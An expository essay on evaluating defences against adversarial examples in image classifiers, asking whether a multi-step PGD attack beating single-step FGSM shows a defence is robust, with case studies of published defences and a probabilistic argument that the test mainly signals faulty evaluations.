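# Does a multi-step attack beating a single-step attack show that a defence is robust?

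## Single-step attacks, multi-step attacks and the test that compares them

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. Most of the research concerns images, where the change can be too small for a person to notice. Researchers have proposed many defences, and they usually test a defence by attacking it. Two especially common attacks are the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which changes the image in one step, and projected gradient descent (PGD), which changes it in many smaller steps.

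PGD should do at least as well as FGSM because it gathers more information about the model. If it does worse, the evaluation is flawed. Many papers also conclude that a defended model is robust because PGD beat FGSM on it. Whether that conclusion holds depends on how the two attacks work and what their success rates can measure.

### The limit and the loss

A claim of robustness needs a threat model, which states what the attacker knows and may change. The usual threat model for images gives the attacker full knowledge of the model, including its parameters (the "white-box" setting), and lets the attacker change each pixel value by at most ε. A changed image x′ is allowed if ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε, where x is the original image and the ∞-norm is the largest change to any single value. A typical ε is 8 for pixel values from 0 to 255, or 8/255 (about 0.031) for values scaled to run from 0 to 1. Carlini,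 Athalye and colleagues (2019) concede in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a checklist for testing defences, that this threat model matches real attackers poorly. They keep it because it is precise enough to test and because a model that fails under it will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones.

Tiny changes do harm because they add up over many inputs. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) shows this with a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. If there are n inputs, the weights have average size m, and the attacker moves every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the total shifts by εmn. The shift grows with n while the limit ε stays fixed, and even a 32-by-32 colour image has 3,072 inputs.

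A neural network has no single list of weights to read off in this way, so the attacker works with the loss instead. The loss L(θ, x, y) is the number that training tries to make small, where θ stands for the model's parameters, x for the image and y for its correct label. The common choice is the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to y. It is near zero when the model is confident and right, and it rises as that probability falls. The attacker's problem is then:

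maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over all changes δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

The attacker wants the model to give a wrong label and tries to increase the loss as a proxy for that goal. A defence can therefore make the loss harder to increase without changing which images the model misclassifies.

### One step and many

FGSM, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, solves the attacker's problem as if the loss were a straight slope:

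x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

Each entry of the gradient ∇ₓL is the rate at which the loss rises as one pixel value increases. The sign function reduces each entry to +1 or −1, so every pixel value moves by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss, according to the gradient at the original image.

For logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, the FGSM step is exactly the worst allowed change, so a multi-step attack can at best match it. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and FGSM with ε = 0.25 on the 0-to-1 scale raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. In a deep network, the loss surface curves, so the slope at x may not predict the loss well a distance ε away.

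The natural remedy is to take a short step, look at the slope again, and repeat. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, proposed this iterative version, and Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, added a random starting point and gave it the form that became standard as PGD:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)) )

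Here xₜ is the image after t steps and α is the step size. The projection Π moves any pixel more than ε from its original value back to the nearest allowed value. PGD recomputes the gradient at the current image xₜ before each step. With one step, α = ε and no random start, PGD is FGSM.

The strength of a PGD attack depends heavily on its settings. A large step size crosses the allowed region quickly but can skip over points where the loss is high, while a small one follows the loss more closely but may not get far enough. The number of steps also matters, because k steps of size α move a pixel by at most kα. Mądry and colleagues trained their network for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour images in ten classes, against seven steps of size 2 with ε = 8. Those steps can move a pixel by up to 14, which is enough to get from the centre of the region to its edge but not quite enough to cross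 its full width of 16. Extra steps do not always help. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) found that with a fixed step size the loss levels off after a few iterations, so a large step count is weak evidence that an attack is strong. Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of steps and checking whether the success rate changes.

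With a random start, the attack computes its first gradient at a point away from the original image. This helps because, in some models, the loss surface curves sharply around the original image and the gradient there is misleading, as Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) showed in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*. Restarts repeat the whole attack from new random points, and the attack counts as successful on an image if any run succeeds.

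Mądry and colleagues published results showing the effect of these settings. They used adversarial training, which trains a model on adversarial examples generated along the way. Besides the CIFAR-10 network, they trained one on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits.

| Network and limit | Attack | Steps | Restarts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 0.3 (scale 0–1) | none | – | – | 98.8% |
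| | FGSM | 1 | – | 95.6% |
| | PGD | 40 | 1 | 93.2% |
| | PGD | 100 | 1 | 91.8% |
| | PGD | 40 | 20 | 90.4% |
| | PGD | 100 | 20 | 89.3% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8 (scale 0–255) | none | – | – | 87.3% |
| | FGSM | 1 | – | 56.1% |
| | PGD | 7 | – | 50.0% |
| | PGD | 20 | – | 45.8% |

Within each dataset, the network is the same in every row and only the attacker's effort changes. On CIFAR-10, accuracy is ten percentage points lower under 20-step PGD than under FGSM.

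### Every attack gives an upper bound

Researchers want to know a model's robust accuracy. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of defences, defines this as the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly under every allowed change. Computing it exactly is infeasible for networks of realistic size, and NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, so researchers estimate it by running attacks.

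A successful attack on an image proves that the model is not robust on that image, because the adversarial example can be inspected. When an attack fails, a better search might still find an adversarial example, because the attack tried only a limited number of points in a region with thousands of dimensions. If the model classifies 40% of inputs correctly under an attack, it is certainly not robust on the other 60%. A different attack might succeed on any number of inputs in that 40%, so the true robust accuracy is anywhere from 0 to 40%.

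Certified robustness is a proved lower bound on robust accuracy, so no attack can reduce the model's accuracy below it. Combined with the upper bound that attacks provide, it can confine robust accuracy to a narrow range. Croce and Hein report an MNIST model with a certified lower bound of 93.32%, and their own attacks left 93.96% of inputs correctly classified, a gap of only 0.64 percentage points. Most defences have no useful certificate, however, which leaves only the upper bound.

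That upper bound can be very loose. Croce and Hein built AutoAttack, a fixed set of four complementary attacks that they propose as a minimum test for any new defence. They ran it on 49 deterministic models, and for all but one it gave a lower accuracy than the original paper had reported. In 13 cases the drop was more than ten percentage points. One CIFAR-10 model had a published robust accuracy of 31.4%. When two versions of PGD were run on that model with the same limit, the one that maximises the cross-entropy loss left 89.48% of inputs correctly classified, while the one that maximises a different loss to push inputs towards chosen wrong labels left none.

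In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) define a model's obscurity to an attack as its average loss under the worst allowed changes minus its average loss under the changes that the attack finds. A high score in an evaluation can come from a strong defence or from high obscurity, and we can't tell which from the score alone.

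### Gradient masking and obfuscated gradients

FGSM and PGD most often miss adversarial examples because of gradient masking, which means that the model's gradients fail to lead an attack to adversarial examples that exist. The term comes from *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), which gives the example of a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels an input by finding the most similar training examples. Its output jumps from one label to another with no slope in between, so an attack has no gradient to follow. Adversarial examples made on a smoothed version of the classifier still fool it. In one of the paper's experiments, attacks that used an adversarially trained model's own gradients succeeded 10.12% of the time, while attacks made on a substitute model and then tried on the original under the same limit succeeded 38.54% of the time.

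Croce and Hein isolate the effect more cleanly. They took a CIFAR-10 model so confident that rounding turned almost every entry of the loss gradient into zero, and PGD failed. They then divided the model's output scores by a constant, which changes none of its decisions and so leaves its robustness the same. PGD now worked, and the measured accuracy under attack dropped.

Masking can arise in training without anyone intending it. When it follows from the design of the defence, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, call the result obfuscated gradients, and they distinguish three kinds:

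- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong because the defence includes an operation with no usable derivative, or because it is numerically unstable.
- Stochastic gradients vary from one evaluation to the next because the defence randomises the input or the network, so that a single sample misjudges the true slope.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients shrink towards zero or grow without bound because the defence chains many rounds of computation, in effect making a very deep network.

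Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), all of which claimed white-box robustness without a proof. They found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and they broke six of those completely and one partially. They could not push the other two, both forms of adversarial training, below their claimed robustness.

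### Where the ordering test comes from

The same paper lists five behaviours that should make an evaluator suspect masked gradients, with the caution that the list may not cover every case:

1. Single-step attacks do better than multi-step ones.
2. Black-box attacks, which do without the model's gradients, do better than white-box attacks.
3. An attack with no limit on the size of the change still falls short of 100% success.
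4. Random sampling within the limit finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none.
5. Raising ε does not raise the success rate.

Four of these compare a stronger attacker with a weaker one and signal a problem if the weaker one does at least as well. The third compares an attack's result with a known answer. An attacker who may change an image without limit should always succeed, because they can replace it with a picture of something else.

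The ordering test checks that a multi-step attack fools the model at least as often as a single-step attack under the same limit. Athalye and colleagues reason that white-box iterative attacks are "strictly stronger than single-step attacks". If the single-step attack does better, the iterative one has probably got stuck at a local optimum of the loss, a point better than those nearby but not the best overall.

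The test then became general advice. In *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses*, Carlini (2018) wrote that when a single-step attack beats an iterative one, the iterative attack is often incorrect. He advised plotting the success rate against the number of steps, plotting the loss as the attack runs, and trying a smaller step size. He added that the model might have obfuscated gradients. The 2019 checklist that replaced his page repeats nearly all of this word for word but omits the remark about obfuscation. It includes "Verify iterative attacks perform better than single-step attacks" among the basic sanity tests, in the part of the list reserved for severe flaws.

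### Three claims

People draw three different conclusions from the ordering test, and the evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

The best-supported claim is that when a single-step attack beats a multi-step attack, the multi-step attack is failing. If FGSM fools the model on more images than PGD does, then PGD missed adversarial examples on some images where FGSM found them within the same limit. This follows regardless of how the defence works. An attacker could run both attacks, keep whichever succeeds, and never do worse than FGSM.

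The reversal is not proof of obfuscation, though, because it can also happen with a model that has no defence. Kurakin and colleagues attacked Inception v3, an undefended image classifier, on 50,000 images from the ImageNet photograph collection. Their iterative attack did better than FGSM only while ε was below 48 on the 0-to-255 scale. Above that, the iterative attack stopped improving, while FGSM reduced accuracy almost to zero by adding so much noise that people could not recognise the pictures either.

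The second claim is the converse, that the expected order means there is no gradient masking. This does not follow logically, and it is false for some models. Tramèr and colleagues studied classifiers trained on single-step adversarial examples. Such training can succeed either by making the model robust throughout the allowed region or by bending its loss surface near the training images so that the single-step attack produces weak examples. The large ImageNet classifiers they tested had done the latter. They resisted single-step attacks but not multi-step ones, which is the expected order, even though the gradient at the original image was masked.

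*Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) goes further and treats a large drop in accuracy from FGSM to a stronger attack as itself a sign of masking. On that view, PGD beating FGSM, which is the expected result, can still suggest masking if the gap is wide. Even so, researchers still infer from passed checks that a defence is free of masking. *Data-Driven Lipschitz Continuity* (2024), which presents a method for making models more robust, checked among other things that accuracy fell towards zero as ε grew and that the modified models withstood adversarial examples made on the originals. The method broke none of the rules on the paper's list, so the paper concluded that it did not suffer from gradient masking. Passing a check that could have exposed masking is some evidence against it, but how much depends on how often masked models also pass.

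The expected order, in which the multi-step attack beats the single-step one, does not by itself show that a defence is robust, because undefended models pass the test too. Inception v3 passed at every small ε in the experiment by Kurakin and colleagues, and it was not robust at any of them. Defenders normally have a narrower argument in mind. They conclude that the true robust accuracy is close to the PGD figure because the model keeps a high accuracy under PGD and PGD beats FGSM.

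A multi-step attack beating a single-step attack sometimes does show that a defence is robust. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had 56.1% accuracy under FGSM, a single-step attack, and 45.8% under 20 steps of PGD, which is the expected order. When Croce and Hein later ran AutoAttack on a CIFAR-10 model from the same paper, its accuracy fell only from a reported 47.04% to 44.04%.

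## The case for counting the result in a defence's favour

The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network passed the ordering test, and its robust accuracy turned out to be close to the PGD figure. Researchers who count the test in a defence's favour think these two facts are connected, because gradient masking should hurt PGD more than FGSM. FGSM uses the gradient only once, while PGD needs a useful gradient at every step.

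Suppose a defence makes the signs of the gradient random at every step. Ten PGD steps of size ε/10 then partly cancel out. Leaving aside the random start, they move a typical pixel value by about √10 × ε/10, or 0.32ε, while FGSM moves it by ε. Neither attack has a useful direction to follow, but FGSM adds about three times as much noise, so it should fool the model at least as often. If the gradient is exactly zero, neither attack moves the image and the two tie. A tie counts as a pass, so the argument is stronger if it requires a clear gain from the extra steps, which is hard to explain if the gradients carry no information.

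Mądry and colleagues offer the most detailed evidence that PGD can search the allowed region well. When they ran it from many random starting points around the same image, the loss rose fairly consistently and levelled off after a small number of steps. They then repeated the attack from 100,000 starting points per image, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. The end points lay about as far apart as random points in the region, so PGD was finding many separate peaks of nearly equal height.

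Within each type of network, the peaks were similar in height, but they were much lower in adversarially trained networks than in ordinary ones. The case for real robustness is that the loss climbs regularly, which suggests that PGD finds the high-loss points that exist, and ends low in the adversarially trained networks, which suggests that there are few to find. Mądry and colleagues conjecture that no attack relying only on the loss gradient will find much better points than PGD does. They concede that isolated higher peaks could exist, although they found none in 100,000 restarts.

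The ordering test is a cheap substitute for this kind of evidence, since it samples the attack's progress at only two points.

### How defenders use the argument

Authors have made this argument for very different defences. Mustafa, Khan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Defense by Restricting the Hidden Space of Deep Neural Networks*, train a network to keep its internal representations of different classes far apart. Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2020), in *Stylized Adversarial Defense*, use a form of adversarial training that pushes each training image towards the style and content of an image from another class. Gupta, Chattopadhyay and Yadav (2021), in *Compressive Sensing Based Adaptive Defence Against Adversarial Images*, reconstruct an image from its strongest frequency components before classifying it. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Adversarial Noise for Adversarial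 Training*, add a second network that learns to correct the wrong labels that adversarial examples produce. Addepalli, Jain and Babu (2022), in *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training*, present DAJAT, which combines adversarial training with heavier alterations of the training images, such as changes in colour and contrast.

The table gives their CIFAR-10 accuracies in per cent, with ε at or very near 8/255. The row for Mustafa and colleagues shows the version that includes PGD adversarial training.

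| Paper | No attack | One step | PGD (number of steps) | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mustafa and colleagues | 91.89 | 74.9 | 46.7 (10) | – |
| Naseer and colleagues | 93.3 | 85.0 | 78.5 (100) | – |
| Gupta and colleagues | 84.41 | 75.33 | 76.0 (40) | – |
| Zhou and colleagues | 82.72 | 76.81 | 44.83 (40) | 39.43 |
| Addepalli and colleagues | 88.64 | 66.99 | 60.74 (500) | 57.05 |

All five papers claim that the defence does not mask gradients. Mustafa and colleagues also claim that the robustness is real, and they give 46.7% as their network's accuracy against the strongest PGD attack. They support this with three checks: iterative attacks beat FGSM, white-box attacks beat black-box ones, and accuracy fell to zero as ε grew. White-box attacks won by a wide margin, since PGD examples made on a different network left accuracy at 88.8%. Their PGD attack was weak, though, and later attacks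 broke the defence. Ten PGD steps of ε/10 can move a pixel value from the centre of the allowed range to its edge only if every step goes in the same direction.

Naseer and colleagues make the no-masking claim from the same three checks, and report that PGD beat FGSM in all their evaluations. Accuracy under PGD fell from 81.1% at 10 steps to 79.8% at 40, 78.5% at 100 and 78.2% at 1,000, so the attack gained slowly and steadily, as the argument requires. But accuracy dropped to 71.8% under a 100-step attack with a different loss, devised by Carlini and Wagner. PGD with 100 steps had therefore missed adversarial examples on at least 6.7% of the images. For a network trained by the method of Mądry and colleagues, the same switch made almost no difference (44.8% under PGD and 45.4% under the other attack). Naseer and colleagues' training method was also a reason to suspect masking from the start,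 because it generates training examples in a single step, and such training can bend the loss surface near the original image.

Gupta and colleagues claim that their compressive-sensing defence does not mask gradients, but the figures they base this on show higher accuracy under multi-step PGD than under single-step FGSM on both of their datasets. On CIFAR-10 the difference is about two of the 250 test images. On MNIST, accuracy is 99.75% under PGD and 93.9% under FGSM. The PGD figure is even higher than the 98.45% that the defence scored on unattacked images, so the PGD attack was not working.

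Gupta and colleagues concluded that PGD was the stronger attack because a plot of the loss for 15 images from each dataset showed a lower loss under PGD for every image. But an attacker wants the loss to be high, so the plot indicates that PGD was the weaker attack, in agreement with the accuracy figures. The comparison could not have settled the matter anyway, because they made their adversarial examples on the classifier alone and applied the reconstruction afterwards, so neither attack used the gradients of the complete defence.

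### How large was the single step?

Zhou and colleagues report the widest gap in the table. Their network's accuracy fell from 76.81% after one PGD step to 44.83% after 40. They ran all five checks that Athalye and colleagues proposed. Accuracy was 70.13% on examples made on another adversarially trained network, compared with 44.83% under direct attack. Where PGD had failed, they tried 100,000 random points within the perturbation limit, ε, and found no adversarial examples. Raising ε from 8/255 to 16/255, 32/255 and 64/255 lowered accuracy to 26.59%, 14.66% and 8.12%. Accuracy fell to 0% when ε was larger than the whole range of pixel values. They conclude that the method does not use gradient masking.

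The first check is weaker than its 32-point gap makes it look, because a single PGD step matches FGSM only if its size is ε. Zhou and colleagues give a step size of 0.007 for PGD and no separate size for the one-step run. Since ε is 8/255, or about 0.031, a step of 0.007 covers only 22% of the permitted distance, while forty such steps could cover it almost nine times. If the one-step run used the same step size, the check compared a small change with a large one, and a larger change usually does more damage whether or not the gradients are masked. The one-step run did 5.9 percentage points of damage, about 16% of the full attack's 37.9, so distance alone could account for most of the gap.

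The multi-step attack would probably still have beaten a proper FGSM run, but by a much smaller margin. On the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, the difference between FGSM and 20-step PGD was about ten points.

AutoAttack lowered the accuracy of Zhou and colleagues' network to 39.43%, so the PGD figure was at least 5.4 points too high. This modest error is consistent with their claim that the network has no severe gradient masking. The error matters more when the method is compared with plain adversarial training, which scored 42.38% under PGD and 39.01% under AutoAttack. The new method's lead shrank from 2.45 points to 0.42, which is less than the variation between training runs. On a different architecture, VGG-19, the lead was about seven points under both attacks. Even if a defence does not mask gradients, that does not show how much robustness it adds.

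### Looking for a plateau

Addepalli and colleagues support their claim of no gradient masking with the most complete evidence of the five. Their model's accuracy fell from 66.99% under FGSM to 61.09% under 20 steps of PGD, then barely moved, to 60.80% at 100 steps and 60.74% at 500. Mądry and colleagues had described this rapid levelling-off. On a smaller network, going from 500 to 1,000 steps lowered accuracy by 0.01 points, and 1,000 random restarts of a 50-step attack lowered it by 0.75 points. They also plotted the loss around individual images and found that it was smooth.

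AutoAttack, which includes an attack that does not use gradients, lowered accuracy below this plateau, to 57.05%. Addepalli and colleagues use AutoAttack, not PGD, for their main comparisons with other methods. They also ran the same attacks on three other adversarially trained networks. Across all four, accuracy under AutoAttack was 2.9 to 3.7 points below the 500-step PGD figure. For this family of defences, a PGD result that has levelled off therefore overstates robustness under AutoAttack by only a few points. This is the best support in these papers for treating a PGD figure as close to the true robustness, but it comes much more from the plateau and the AutoAttack results than from PGD beating FGSM.

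Kang and Baek (2026) make a version of the argument in *Fluently Lying*, which studies an object detector, a model that locates and labels the objects in a picture. The detector is a spiking neural network, whose units communicate in brief pulses. Ten steps of PGD cut its mean average precision, a standard accuracy score from 0 to 1, from 0.528 to 0.042, and Kang and Baek do not defend it. They focus on the fact that it still reported about 71% as many objects as before, nearly all of them wrongly, whereas other detectors under attack report almost nothing.

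To rule out masked gradients as the explanation, they cite several results, including that longer attacks remove more detections. Ten steps of PGD removed 29.0% of detections, while 100 steps of APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, removed 89.0%. Both attacks are multi-step, so this result does not compare a multi-step attack with a single-step one. It does suggest that the gradients carry information, because the attack works by lowering the detector's confidence and the longer run evidently lowered it further. However, the ten-step attack reduced the detector's precision score slightly more, by 92.0% compared with 89.4% for the 100-step attack, so whether this pair of attacks passes the check depends on which outcome the evaluator counts.

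### The record of adversarial training

The best evidence for trusting the test comes from PGD adversarial training. When Athalye and colleagues re-examined it in 2018, they noted that Mądry and colleagues had checked for all five warning signs in their own evaluation. The network kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031. Of the seven defences in the same study that relied on obfuscated gradients, five fell to 5% accuracy or below and one fell to 9%. The seventh kept 55%, but Athalye and colleagues attacked it on the easier MNIST digits because its developers had not claimed robustness on CIFAR-10.

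AutoAttack later lowered the robust accuracy of a CIFAR-10 model from the original paper by only three points, so most of what the network had learned carried over to attacks it had not seen. This was not guaranteed, because a network trained on PGD examples could learn to resist only PGD and remain vulnerable to other attacks.

Adversarial training has since improved, though slowly. Addepalli and colleagues described it in 2022 as the most successful defence strategy. On the larger of their two CIFAR-10 architectures, the original PGD method scored 52.19% under AutoAttack, and their best version reached 57.81% without extra training data, which still left more than four in ten images misclassified under attack. Adversarial training is also difficult to scale to ImageNet, and training against one kind of change gives limited protection against others, as the 2018 study had already reported.

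In 2026, Kang and Baek still list adversarial training among the standard defences for object detectors, but it failed on their spiking detector. During 20 rounds of training, precision on unattacked images fell from 0.59 to 0.16, and precision under PGD was hardly better at the end than at the start. A second spiking detector, trained the same way, lost some accuracy on unattacked images and gained some robustness, as is usual.

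### How often broken defences must fail

One defence that passed the test and survived cannot show that the test is informative, because it would also have passed a test that every defence passes. The test's value depends on how often broken defences pass too. Suppose for simplicity that every defence is either robust or masked, that all robust defences pass, and that a share q of the masked ones also pass. A pass then multiplies the odds that a defence is robust by 1/q.

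The 2018 study gives a rough starting point, since two of its nine defences did not rely on obfuscated gradients. Before any test, a defence from such a group has a 22% chance of being sound. If only one masked defence in ten passes, a pass raises that chance to 74%. The chance rises to 36% if half of them pass and to 24% if nine in ten do.

Athalye and colleagues did not count how many of the seven obfuscated defences failed the ordering test, and their case studies show why counting would be hard. In its original evaluation, stochastic activation pruning, which randomly switches off parts of the network, was attacked only with a single gradient step, so there was no multi-step result to compare. Thermometer encoding, which converts each pixel value into a string of ones and zeros, failed a different check. Its accuracy was 80% under a white-box iterative attack but only 67% under adversarial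 examples made on another model.

Masking can also appear without the single-step attack beating the multi-step one. Addepalli and colleagues saw this while training one version of their larger network with a fixed ε and a two-step attack. After the 87th pass through the training data, accuracy on unattacked images rose and accuracy under 20-step PGD suddenly dropped. The multi-step attack worked well on this network, so the masking was visible in the low accuracy under that attack, and checking whether the single-step attack was stronger would not have helped to find it.

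The compressive-sensing defence fails the ordering test on its own published figures, so q is below one. But a pass is substantial evidence of robustness only if q is small, meaning that most broken defences fail the test as this one did.

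## The case for treating the test only as a warning

One published defence that fails the ordering test shows that broken defences sometimes fail it, but not that most do. The researchers who proposed the test offered it as a way to catch faulty evaluations and warned against treating a pass as reassuring. They never claimed that most broken defences would fail it.

### The original advice

Athalye and colleagues cautioned that their five signs might not describe every masked model. Carlini and colleagues included the test in a checklist, but they call the checklist's items "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a complete evaluation. They think it likely that some completely ineffective defences satisfy every item, while some of the strongest, including the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, do not. Their first entry under severe flaws is a warning not to follow the list mindlessly.

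Carlini and colleagues included each check because they knew of several flawed evaluations it would have exposed. This is good evidence that the checks catch some bad evaluations, but it doesn't show how many they miss.

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) take the same view in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, which breaks thirteen published defences. One was a group of networks trained to make diverse predictions, and its developers had reported results for FGSM and several multi-step attacks. Tramèr and colleagues remark that the FGSM results are useful only because they might signal gradient masking, in particular if FGSM finds adversarial examples that the multi-step attacks miss. FGSM did worse than the multi-step attacks on this defence, as it should, but Tramèr and colleagues did not count this in the defence's favour and went on to break it.

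Some developers of defences also explain only what failing the test indicates. *Fortified Networks* (2018) recommends confirming that iterative attacks with small steps always beat a larger single step. It says that if they do not, the iterative attack may be stuck where masking has made the gradients unreliable.

Other papers treat passing the test as reassurance. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) tests image classifiers that imitate features of human vision, such as the way the eye fixates on different points. Five-step PGD did at least as well as FGSM against these classifiers, and the paper concludes that gradient obfuscation is "likely not an issue". Zhou and colleagues went further and ruled out masking after their defence passed all five checks.

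### How much a pass is worth

Concluding that a defence is robust because it passes the test is the fallacy of affirming the consequent. If a defence is robust and the attacks work properly, PGD will fool at least as many images as FGSM. But the same result occurs with undefended models and some models with masked gradients, so it does not show that a defence is robust.

Masking can even widen the margin by which a model passes the test. *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (2020) tracks a model during training on single-step adversarial examples. Early on, FGSM and PGD raise the model's loss by similar amounts. Once masking begins, PGD raises the loss far more than FGSM does at ε = 8/255.

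Athalye and colleagues point out that an attacker needs only one way to bypass a defence, whereas a defender has to show that no attack can succeed. A multi-step attack beating a single-step attack cannot show that.

A defender can fairly reply that evidence does not have to amount to proof. But if nearly all robust defences pass and most broken ones do too, a failure tells us far more than a pass. Count a defence as robust if its true robust accuracy is close to the figure its developers report. Suppose that 20% of new defences are robust, that 98% of those pass the test, and that 80% of the rest pass too. These percentages are illustrative, not measured. Among 1,000 defences they give:

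| | Pass | Fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust | 196 | 4 | 200 |
| Not robust | 640 | 160 | 800 |
| Total | 836 | 164 | 1,000 |

Of the 836 defences that pass, 196 are robust, so a pass raises the probability that a defence is robust from 20% to about 23%. Of the 164 that fail, only 4 are robust, so a failure lowers it from 20% to about 2%. A pass multiplies the odds of robustness by about 1.2, while a failure divides them by ten. Failing the test can therefore be strong evidence that a defence is not robust, even when passing it is only weak evidence that the defence is.

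A high pass rate among broken defences is plausible, because single-step adversarial training can produce masked models that pass. The rate is probably even higher among published ones. The test has been standard advice since 2018, so a developer who sees FGSM beat PGD knows that reviewers may object, and can change the step size or add steps until PGD beats FGSM. This usually improves the attack, which is the purpose of the advice. But because the developer may have tuned the attack this way, readers learn less about the defence from a published pass.

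### When a multi-step attack cannot lose

The test relies on the claim that multi-step attacks are strictly stronger than single-step ones. For one version of the multi-step attack, we can prove the slightly weaker claim that it never does worse than FGSM, a single-step attack.

Take a model that always gives the same answer to the same image, and a multi-step attack that meets three conditions:

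1. It starts at the original image, so x₀ = x.
2. Its first step is the FGSM step, so x₁ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)).
3. It succeeds if the model misclassifies any of the points x₁, x₂, …, xₖ that it visits.

If FGSM succeeds on an image, the model misclassifies the FGSM example, x₁. The multi-step attack visits x₁, so by the third condition it also succeeds on that image. It therefore fools the model on every image that FGSM does, and possibly on more.

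The proof requires only that the model always gives the same answer to the same input, so robust models, undefended models and models with badly masked gradients will all pass. In the calculation above, both pass rates become 100%, and a pass leaves the probability of robustness at its initial 20%. A failure would mean that the code contains a mistake.

A clear win for the multi-step attack shows that the later gradients helped it find adversarial examples. This is evidence that the attack works, but each extra image on which it succeeds is one more image on which the model is not robust, and so lowers the defence's score.

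APGD, Croce and Hein's self-adjusting version of PGD, comes close to meeting the three conditions. Its first step has size 2ε, and the projection then brings every pixel value back to the edge of the allowed range, so if APGD starts at the original image, this step produces exactly the FGSM example. APGD also keeps the highest-loss point it has found, so its final loss cannot be lower than the loss at the FGSM example.

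That guarantee concerns the loss, and a higher loss does not always mean a wrong answer. Suppose there are three classes. For one input, the model gives the correct class a probability of 0.40 and the others 0.45 and 0.15, so it is wrong, with a cross-entropy loss of 0.92. For another, it gives the correct class 0.36 and the others 0.32 each, so it is right, but the loss is higher, at 1.02. An attack that keeps only the input with the highest loss could discard the first and keep the second. This cannot happen with two classes, because the model is then wrong exactly when the probability of the correct class falls below one half.

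### Three settings that break the guarantee

PGD as researchers usually run it violates all three conditions, so it can lose to FGSM.

The first difference is that PGD takes small steps. Suppose that the loss along FGSM's direction rises to a low peak at a distance of 0.3ε, dips, and then climbs high enough near ε for the model to make a mistake. FGSM moves the full distance ε in one step, so it passes the dip and causes the mistake. PGD with steps of ε/10 reaches the low peak after three steps. Because the loss falls on the far side, PGD then moves back and forth around the peak until it runs out of steps. Athalye and colleagues mean this kind of trap when they say that a single-step attack can beat a multi-step one because the latter is stuck in a local optimum.

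The second departure is the random start. It usually helps, but combined with a small number of small steps it can make PGD weaker than FGSM, even on a model whose gradients are perfect. In a linear classifier, for example, the gradient points in the most harmful direction everywhere, and FGSM moves every pixel value by ε in that direction. Suppose PGD starts each pixel value at a random position between −ε and +ε from the original and takes ten steps of ε/10. All ten steps go the right way, but together they cover only ε, and the range is 2ε wide. Pixel values that start on the harmful side of the original reach the edge, while the rest stop short by ε/2 on average. The average pixel value therefore ends 0.75ε from the original in the harmful direction, so PGD shifts the classifier's score by about three quarters as much as FGSM does. With the seven steps of ε/4 that Mądry and colleagues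 used in training, the average is 0.98ε, so the loss of strength is small.

This may explain an oddity that Tramèr and colleagues noticed in the evaluation of the diverse group of networks. An iterative attack that started from the original image tended to beat PGD, which differed only in starting from a random point. The developers had used ten steps of ε/10 for both attacks, the setting at which a random start weakens an attack the most. This result, among other signs, led Tramèr and colleagues to suspect that the attacks had not converged.

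The third departure is to return only the last point. *Fortified Networks* describes PGD this way, and so do Tramèr and colleagues in their summary of standard methods. An attack can fool the model at step 40, move on because the loss is still rising or because a step overshoots, and finish at step 100 on an image that the model classifies correctly. The evaluation then records a failure even though the attack had already succeeded.

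Keeping every success takes almost no extra work and can affect the result. Tramèr and colleagues had already reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 from a reported 57% to below 20% for another of the thirteen defences, which combines many binary classifiers. They then targeted each wrong label in turn, ran each attack from five starting points, and counted any point along the way that fooled the model as a success. Together, these three changes reduced accuracy to below 5%.

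Ordinary PGD can do worse than FGSM, so the ordering test gives some information in practice, mainly about whether the attack works. A careful evaluator who sees a reversal will fix the attack, and the simplest complete fix is to add the FGSM example to the points it checks. The test can then no longer fail, so a pass is weaker evidence about the defence when the evaluation is more careful.

### What a reversed order proves

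When a single-step attack beats PGD, PGD must have missed some adversarial examples, but the result doesn't show why. The defence may have masked its gradients, or the person running the attack may have made a mistake. Carlini and colleagues lean towards the second explanation.

When a multi-step attack does worse than a single-step attack, the most commonly suspected causes are too few steps or steps that are too small. Carlini and colleagues report that at ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, white-box attacks generally converge within 100 or 1,000 steps of size 1 on the 0-to-255 scale, though researchers have found cases that needed a million. Attacks with smaller steps need more of them. A ten-step attack that does worse than FGSM may therefore not have run for long enough.

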